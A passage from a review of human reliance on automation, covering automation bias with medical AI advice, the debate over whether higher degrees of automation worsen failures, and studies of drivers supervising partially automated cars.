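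This is much stronger evidence of benefit than there was for the earlier software. But the trial measured how many cancers the radiologists and software found together, so it does not show that automation bias has disappeared. Radiologists might still have missed some cancers that the software scored as low risk and that they would have found unaided.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for the bias directly in 2025. They gave six written cases, along with ChatGPT's advice, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only unaltered advice. The course was evidently not enough to protect them. But the study again had no unaided group, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of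 good advice.

Doctors who rely on good advice may also get worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after.

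Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients they examined without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have become used to waiting for the AI's highlights and searched less actively without them. This resembles Bainbridge's prediction for plant operators, although she expected skills to fade over years.

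Other changes could have caused some or all of the drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the rate before AI arrived. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so something besides lost skill probably changed. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to assign some doctors to regular AI use and others to none, then test both groups without AI.

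Lost skill would matter most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. If the AI is always available and more than makes up for the loss, patients could still be better off. Trainees may never develop the skill needed to check the AI, as Bainbridge feared for operators who had never run a plant by hand.

### The cost of overriding good advice

Doctors who reject advice can also be wrong. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

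Suppose a physician who is right 36% of the time always prefers their own diagnosis to that of an AI that is right 83% of the time. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases

- the AI is wrong and the physician right in 0.17 × 36 ≈ 6, and
- the AI is right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 64 ≈ 53.

If the physician rejected every AI diagnosis that differed from their own, they would correct six of the AI's errors but replace 53 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Accepting every diagnosis would be far better, though it would leave 17 errors in place. The physician can improve on the AI's 83% accuracy only by overriding it selectively, when their own answer is more likely to be right.

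Microsoft tested the AI and the physicians separately, so its figures do not show how often physicians would accept the AI's advice or which errors they would catch. A specialist would presumably do better than a generalist on cases in their own field. Even a physician who is usually less accurate may have information the AI lacks, such as that a sample got mixed up. A reviewer needs to look for specific reasons to doubt the advice, because simply disagreeing with it is a weak reason when the AI is much more accurate.

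A remedy that makes people less likely to follow any advice, correct or wrong, can thus do harm. Researchers should count how often it leads people to reject correct advice as well as how often it stops them from following wrong advice.

### Accountability, training and a second person

In the study with the false fire warning, Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led pilots to check more, or conscientious pilots may just both check more and feel more accountable.

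Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had more success with students in 2000. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Professional pilots are already accountable for their decisions, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. The results also suggest that managers should choose carefully what they hold people accountable for, because a doctor judged mainly on the number of scans read per hour has a reason to check less.

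Adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, in which half the crews were pairs and half were single pilots. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six events the aid didn't report and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. A similar study of professional pilots also found no advantage for pairs. In the student experiment, the second person had 75 multiplication problems to work on while monitoring, so both members of the pair were busy, and both saw the aid's instructions.

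We can therefore infer little from the experiment about a second person who judges the evidence independently. Two radiologists who read a mammogram separately can catch each other's errors because neither has seen the other's opinion. If both first see the same AI mark, they may make the same mistake.

Skitka also tested training and reminders. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not reduce errors, and neither did telling students that they must check. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unreported events. The training clearly reduced commission errors, though students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, state in their review that training did not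 help crews.

### Confidence displays and explanations

An aid that shows how confident it is in each case could help people judge when checking is most worthwhile. In their 2006 icing experiment, McGuirl and Sarter told 15 instructor pilots only how reliable the aid was overall. Another 15 saw its confidence as conditions changed. The second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working. Lee and See's work on trust would predict this result, because the pilots could adjust their reliance from case to case.

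But the displayed confidence has to match the aid's accuracy. If a system shows as much confidence when it is wrong as when it is right, the display gives people another reason to believe its errors. People must also be able to act usefully on a low-confidence warning. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI's predictions but did not improve their final decisions. When the AI's confidence was low, participants had too little knowledge beyond the AI's own to correct it.

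Explanations do not always help people spot bad advice, though designers often hope they will. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had breathing failure, using written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with highlights. Some of its highlights marked parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease, yet they did not significantly reduce the harm.

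Explanations can help when they make an AI's answers easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and they made the answer much quicker to verify. Highlighting an area of an X-ray doesn't make checking much quicker, because the clinician still has to judge whether that area shows disease. A quotation from the patient's record is easier to check, because the clinician can look it up.

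### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. If the answers differ, they have a reason to look again. The students who opened the right readings without taking them in had no such reason. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, using a task about the nutrients in meals. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but they also tended to be less popular, so people might avoid them at work.

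When the AI is more accurate, deciding first may lead people to defend their own wrong answer. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the two groups that used AI was not significant. The trial did not focus on cases with wrong advice, where deciding first should help most.

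AI can also check a person's work. Robert Korom and colleagues tested this in 2025 at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, using an OpenAI model that reviewed clinicians' notes during a visit and alerted them to possible errors. The clinicians made their own assessments and could then reconsider them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Outside doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups.

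## Whether more automation makes failures worse, 1995 to 2024

In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians made the decisions and the AI only commented on them. The developers could have let it propose treatments or even order them. Handing over more of a task usually improves results while the machine works, but it may leave people less able to cope when the machine fails. Bainbridge suggested this in 1983. Researchers began to test it in the 1990s by comparing aids that did different amounts of the same task, and they still disagree about whether it is true.

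### Removing the aid

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Some versions of the task left more of the decision to people than others. The program then failed, and participants had to decide without it.

Automation slowed people's decisions after the failure, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People who had kept more control over the decision lost less awareness. Keeping control did not seem to take much extra effort, since workload ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

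Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lost skill, poor vigilance and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing. People can accept a recommended route without working out what each piece of information means for the choice, as they would have to if they chose the route themselves. Lost skill is less plausible in a laboratory experiment because skills usually take longer to fade.

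The effect also depends on which part of a task the machine does. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a control task that kept changing as they worked. While the computer worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. Automating the choice of action, by contrast, was associated with higher situation awareness.

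### The four-stage model

Sheridan's ten-level scale cannot describe such differences well, because it puts all automation on a single line. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model with four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level. A device that helps a person with diabetes control their blood sugar could include all four:

1. **Information acquisition.** A sensor measures blood sugar. At a low level of automation it passes on every reading. At a high level it filters them and shows only the abnormal ones.
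2. **Information analysis.** At a low level, the device extends the recent trend to predict the next hour. At a high level, it combines blood sugar, meals and earlier insulin doses into a single risk score.
3. **Decision and action selection.** At a low level, the device offers several possible insulin doses. At a high level, it settles on one.
4. **Action implementation.** A pump delivers the dose, so the person does not have to inject it.

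The stages are partly independent. A device could do all the analysis and leave the dose to the patient, or a pump could deliver a dose that the patient worked out on paper.

One device has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates a later stage, or automates a stage to a higher level, and does no less at the other stages. The model cannot rank every pair of devices, such as when one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the choosing.

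### Combining 18 experiments

Wickens called the suspected trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In 2014 he, Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Two versions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

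Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares the versions two at a time. If the more automated version of a pair also ranks higher on the outcome, the pair agrees, and if it ranks lower, the pair disagrees. With *C* pairs that agree and *D* that disagree,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*₁*P*₂)

where *P*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *P*₂ the number that differ in the outcome. Tau runs from −1 (the rankings are opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (they are the same). Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs agree and none disagree, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

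Onnasch and colleagues averaged tau across experiments. The last column gives the probability that, if automation had no effect, the average would be at least this far from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the aid working | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the aid fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
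| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure and lower situation awareness. Workload also tended to fall, but this result was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The evidence for a benefit is much stronger than the evidence for a cost. The significance tests covered only effects in the predicted direction. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values, and only the improvement in routine performance would remain significant. The individual experiments also disagreed about situation awareness, which fell in five, did not change significantly in four and rose in two.

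Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment with two versions scores +1 or −1 if the difference between them is statistically significant and 0 if it isn't, however large or small the difference is. A designer needs to know the size. If a more automated aid saves a minute each time it works but adds an hour each time it fails, it saves time overall only if it works more than 60 times for every failure. The meta-analysis can't be used to estimate either the time saved or the time added.

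### Analysing information and choosing actions

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the harm increases most when automation begins to select actions as well as analyse information. Six of the experiments compared versions with and without action selection. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure.

The second figure is striking but rests on little evidence, since only two of the six experiments had measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's group. The proposed explanation for the boundary is that people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. Operators who choose each action keep a working knowledge of the system, which they may lose when the automation chooses for them.

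The icing experiment with 27 pilots fits this idea, since wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. A later experiment did not find that difference. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 result is evidence against the idea, because situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the action. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis on this evidence, but two experiments are too few for a design rule.

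Endsley and Kiris had favoured intermediate levels of automation to keep most of the benefits and avoid most of the drawbacks. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation was free of drawbacks. They advised that if people may have to take over, designers should leave them some role in both choosing and carrying out actions.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that these findings applied to professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Those four showed little sign of a trade-off.

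This is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it seems. Only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure. Its result was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, so it counted as zero in the ranking method. Another study had only six participants.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). According to their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the data came from a 2002 experiment. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation.

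Each scenario began with a test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. One relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island, and the crew could stop the leak by closing a separate block valve. Another disturbance and then an automatic shutdown made the relief valves open again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve more than once.

The degree of automation made no significant difference to workload or to how well and how quickly crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. But operators felt more out of the loop as automation increased, and said they cooperated less well with it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should be cautious about using the lumberjack model.

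### Whether the nuclear study was a fair test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer aid itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the aid kept working. An aid designed for managing faults might well help people handle one, and a better aid might help them more.

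Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that when the valve stuck, the aid stopped too, because it could not go on to the next step of the procedure. This partly answers the objection, since the crews did lose some support. But unlike an aid that gives wrong advice, one that stops at a particular step shows the crew where to look.

Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews gained anything in routine work that they might lose in a failure. In an earlier experiment described in the same slides, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on how participants handled failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the computer system.

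The rise in situation awareness is doubtful too. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the meta-analysis also used loose measures. It counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness, although people can make these errors for other reasons. Both criticisms are fair, so neither study settles how more automation affects situation awareness.

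The operators' ratings fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight. The ratings are useful as a warning, but people new to a system may also dislike it for reasons unrelated to how they would perform in a failure.

The last objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the original analysis might have lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, but that figure assumes an effect of a certain size. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one, which could still matter in a nuclear plant.

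### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Most experiments used the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function, while some researchers counted anything the automation did that people had not expected.

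Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three categories of automation failure. In an *elementary* failure, part of the automation breaks, for example from a programming error or a loss of power. In a *systemic* failure, the automation may work as designed but receive bad data or meet conditions it was not designed for. In an *interaction breakdown*, people cannot tell what the automation is doing or what it can do.

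The Royal Majesty shows why the narrow definition is inadequate. Only the antenna cable broke, while the autopilot and GPS receiver worked as designed, so the failure was systemic. Asiana 214 involved an interaction breakdown, because the captain did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed.

The journal published 15 commentaries on the article. One of them, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), proposed a different classification and argued that, to an operator, any loss of the automation's support is a failure, whatever its cause. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Randall Mumaw, 2024) emphasized displays, because automation can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if the crew cannot see what it is doing.

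Endsley accepted the stuck valve as a realistic failure, which Wickens and colleagues had not, but shared their other objections. She added that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the fault had remained difficult, because some crews did not find the solution or did not apply it again in later scenarios. This evidence shows that the task was hard, but not that the later faults surprised the crews.

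Endsley also cited a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which she classed as involving pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This confirms that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but it cannot show that more automation makes the problem worse, because the list leaves out comparable failures on less automated aircraft and failures that crews handled well.

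Endsley described the lumberjack effect as probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the model makes a general prediction and should hold in realistic work. Endsley is right that an average effect need not appear in every study. But unless its supporters say how large they expect the effect to be, and in what conditions, no result could count against it.

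The type of failure probably explains some of the disagreement. When an aid stops working, people have to take over its work, and a more automated aid leaves them more to do. When it gives wrong advice, they may follow it. When the plant fails and the aid still works, more automation may give them more time to deal with the fault. The lumberjack effect could hold in the first two cases but not in the third.

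### Rail signallers and a closed platform

Rail signallers decide which route each train takes and in what order trains pass through junctions. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. They used a training simulator of their own area with three degrees of automation:

- *Low*: the signaller set every route by hand.
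- *Medium*: the signaller set up fixed paths, and trains that arrived at the start of a path followed it automatically.
- *High*: a program used the timetable and the trains' delays to choose and set routes.

All three are in normal use on British railways. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and after 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The high-automation program could not reliably route trains around the closed platform, so the signallers had to intervene, although the program continued to handle trains elsewhere.

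Every two minutes the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9.

| Degree of automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Overall performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Medium | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| High | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload rose most sharply with high automation, a mild form of what Wiener called clumsy automation, but it stayed below the level that signallers reported for manual work on a normal day's timetable. Performance was better with medium or high automation than with none, but did not differ significantly between the two, so in this case the simpler system gave much of the benefit of the more complex one.

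Balfe and colleagues also found that, with high automation, signallers spent about six minutes of each 15-minute period leaning back and watching the screens passively, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. After the closure they sat up and became more active. Passive watching may be a sensible way to save effort, as long as something prompts the signaller to stop. Here a researcher announced the closure, but signallers would have had no such prompt if the program had sent a train the wrong way without warning.

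The experiment supports the routine half of the lumberjack effect with experienced operators doing a realistic version of their own job, but it provides little evidence about the failure half. The simulator gave only one performance score for the whole session, so Balfe and colleagues could not compare performance before and after the closure. They did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated test of it for signalling, and they never removed the program altogether.

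### What a decisive test would need

A decisive experiment would give trained operators the same realistic task with different degrees of automation. At least one version would only analyse information, another would recommend actions and a third would carry them out. All versions would need equally clear displays, so that the effects of a poor display are not mistaken for effects of automation.

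The researchers would measure performance while the aid worked and after it failed. They would test the loss of the aid, wrong advice and faults in the plant separately, since the effects may differ. They would also need to ask operators about the system's current state before and during the failure, without revealing the failure, because asking afterward which readings mattered would be too late.

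The failure should be a surprise, so each crew can provide only one clean result, and the experiment needs many crews. Suppose 80% of crews handle the failure well with a low degree of automation and 60% do so with a high degree. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 80 crews in each group, whereas the nuclear study had eight crews in all.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter. Otherwise, a non-significant result could again mean either that automation makes no difference or that the study was too small to find one. The psychologist Shayne Loft suggested Bayesian statistics for this purpose, because they can measure the evidence for no effect as well as for an effect. No single simulator is likely to have 160 licensed crews available, so several would probably have to run the same scenarios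 and combine their results.

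## Drivers who supervise their cars, 1999 to 2026

Drivers are much easier to recruit for studies than licensed nuclear crews, and since the mid-2010s many have supervised automation on the way to work. If the automation makes a mistake at motorway speed, they may have only two or three seconds to notice and correct it.

### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, divides driving automation into six levels.

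| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in without being asked |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system is on |
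| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car might go for months without a mistake, but its driver would still have to watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. Most of the research below concerns Level 2, or partial driving automation, although many early experiments simulated systems that were not yet on sale.

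### A merging car

In 1997, engineers demonstrated cars that drove themselves in a close group, or platoon, on a highway in San Diego. Two years later the Dutch psychologist Dick de Waard and colleagues tested what drivers would do if such a system failed. Twenty people drove a simulator, sometimes by hand and sometimes with automatic steering and speed control. In the automated drives they either led the platoon or followed the car ahead by one second or a quarter of a second. In one of the drives they led, another car merged just in front of them and the automation did not react. Unless the driver braked, the gap between the two cars would be 0.1 metres.

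Ten of the 20 drivers never pressed the brake, according to a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. Their average heart rate fell slightly during the emergency, from 73.4 to 71.9 beats a minute. This could mean they were not alarmed, but heart rate also tends to dip briefly when people notice something new.

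The experiment therefore does not show whether these drivers failed to see the danger or saw it and left it to the car. They had some reason to leave it. At 100 km/h a quarter of a second is only seven metres, so people who had just driven at that distance may have thought the system could handle tiny gaps. They also could not get hurt in a simulator. In *Reply to Comments on `Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'*, de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) responded to questions about using a simulator. In a later talk on automated driving, *Automatisch rijden*, de Waard maintained that old research of this kind was still relevant.

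Other experiments in the 2014 review suggest that warning time makes a large difference. In one, the automation failed two seconds before a bend, and none of the five drivers stayed on the road. In another, inattentive drivers heard a warning five or seven seconds before they reached a stationary object, and they avoided it. In a third, 44 people each experienced two failures without a clear warning. Only 16 responded to the first, but 36 responded to the second. This is a clearer first-failure effect than Thackray and Touchstone found with their simulated radar.

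### Two reviews of workload

De Winter and colleagues combined 32 studies that measured workload by questionnaire, mostly the NASA Task Load Index. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. All 15 studies of cars that steered themselves found lower workload than in manual driving.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, came to a different conclusion. They combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, all comparing manual driving with Level 2. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads. Because the studies used different measures, Vasta and Biondi converted each result into an effect size, which is roughly

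(average with automation − average by hand) / standard deviation.

An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings average 40 with manual driving and 34 with automation, and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive effect size in the table means the measure was higher with automation. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

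| Outcome | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, questionnaires | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, physiological signals | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, response tests | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
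| Side activities, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The overall effect of automation on workload is close to zero, partly because the questionnaires and the response tests gave opposite results. The questionnaires lean towards lower workload with automation, as in the earlier review, and their interval includes a reduction of almost half a standard deviation. The response tests suggest slightly higher workload, because drivers reacted more slowly to a light or vibration while the automation was on. But bored or drowsy drivers also react slowly, so Vasta and Biondi advise against using these tests alone.

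The two reviews also covered different kinds of driving. De Winter and colleagues included studies of any car that steered and controlled its own speed, even if the driver did not have to watch the road. Almost all the studies used simulators, and the average experiment lasted about an hour. A driver who must keep watching no longer steers but has to check the car instead. In the newer review, people with a second task rated their workload clearly lower with automation (−0.58), while those without one reported almost no difference (−0.06). The reviews therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Automation seems to make driving feel easier if people can use their spare capacity for something else.

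### Publication bias

Researchers are more likely to write up a clear difference than a null result, and journals are more likely to print it. As a result, a review of published studies can overstate an effect. The problem is worst in small studies, because their results vary more and only a large difference reaches statistical significance. Reviewers can check for it by testing whether the less precise studies report larger effects.

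Vasta and Biondi found this pattern for workload (a rank correlation of 0.34) and for side activities (0.56), but not for gaze (0.10, not significant), so the shift of gaze is the most trustworthy of their three main results. For workload, including the missing studies would probably bring the average even closer to zero. The check isn't conclusive, since small studies may also differ from large ones in other ways, such as the tasks they use.

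### Where drivers look and what else they do

An effect size of 0.51 means about 70% of manual drivers look away from the road less than the average driver using automation does, if the scores follow a normal curve. In one simulator study from the earlier review, people looked at the road 72% of the time when driving by hand and 53% when the car steered and controlled its speed.

Some of these glances may be useful, because a supervisor needs to check the instrument panel to see what the automation is doing. But drivers also looked more at things beside the road and less at the road itself. How they use the freed attention seems to depend on their goals. Military drivers asked to look out for roadside objects spotted 47% of them in an automated convoy, compared with 39% when driving by hand. De Winter and colleagues concluded that automation can improve situation awareness in people who try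 to observe their surroundings, but worsens it in those who turn to other tasks.

Side activities such as eating or using a phone increased a lot in simulators but not significantly on real roads. The simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers, and people may take risks in a simulator that they would avoid in traffic. But the effect on roads could be larger than 0.11, because in most of the road studies researchers were watching the drivers or restricted their phone use.

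People take up other activities in real cars on closed tracks. In one study, 10 of 12 people reached into the back of the car and six sent texts or emails. In another, eight of 30 fell asleep, even though the researchers had told them the steering could fail. Vasta and Biondi also describe two studies in which only people with experience of partial automation did more side tasks while using it, so short experiments with beginners would miss such a change.

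### A month with a Volvo or a Tesla

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to follow drivers for longer. In the first study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 for a month. By the end they were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using its partial automation, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. The ratios do not show how often either behaviour occurred, so both could still have been rare.

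*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a larger study, which followed 29 people with the same model for a month. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the automation on than when driving by hand. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. It had the newest attention reminders, but the researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, so they could not tell whether the software made a difference.

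Drivers chose when to switch the automation on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or answer a message. If so, the automation did not cause all of the extra distraction, though it did make those activities easier to continue.

Another 14 people, who had never used partial automation, drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored their attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands for a short time, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then gave more insistent warnings. If the warnings went unanswered, it slowed to a stop and blocked the automation for the rest of the trip. Drivers could reset the sequence by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial.

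The drivers received 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with the system on, about one every three miles, and usually responded within three seconds. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to stop a warning before it escalated. They also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds before, during and after each reminder.

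The reminders mainly trained drivers to respond to reminders, so a carmaker that counted only escalations would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. The study does not report how the same people behaved when driving by hand, and 14 drivers are too few to show how common this habit is among Tesla owners.

### Takeover time

Takeover time is the time from a warning or visible hazard until the driver takes control by braking, steering or pressing a button. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The average of these was 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

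The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because drivers take longer when they have more time. The highest comes from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is a poor measure of how fast they could have reacted. In studies that compared a long and a short deadline, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one.

Comparisons within the same study are more informative about what delays people:

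- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, or about 42 metres at 70 mph.
- A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds.
- People were a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- A warning by sound or vibration was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual one, although few studies compared them.

Drivers respond better the second time they have to take over, so experiments that average over repeated takeovers can overstate how well an ordinary driver would respond to a failure they may meet only once. The best driving studies therefore surprise each person only once, as Molloy and Parasuraman did.

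Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions tend to involve the slowest drivers, and an average doesn't show how long those drivers take. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow the skewed (log-normal) curve typical of response times. One driver in 20 would then need almost 6 seconds, and one in 100 about 8. A system designed to give everyone 3 seconds would leave a large share of drivers with too little time.

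Takeover time also does not measure how well people drive once they have taken over. Someone can grab the wheel quickly and steer into another lane without looking. A driver who never reacts has no takeover time and may be left out of the average. Only five of the studies used a real car.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Trent Victor and colleagues tested drivers who were already looking at the road, whereas takeover research often assumes that the difficulty is getting drivers to look up. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports their three experiments, in which 106 drivers supervised a Volvo on a Swedish test track. The car appeared to drive itself, but a hidden arrangement let a safety driver in the back seat control it.

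*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 76 of these drivers in more detail. Before setting off, they learned that the car could miss objects in its lane and that they had to step in when needed. Sixty had classroom training. All 76 then followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h without any problem, and received reminders if they looked away too much. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

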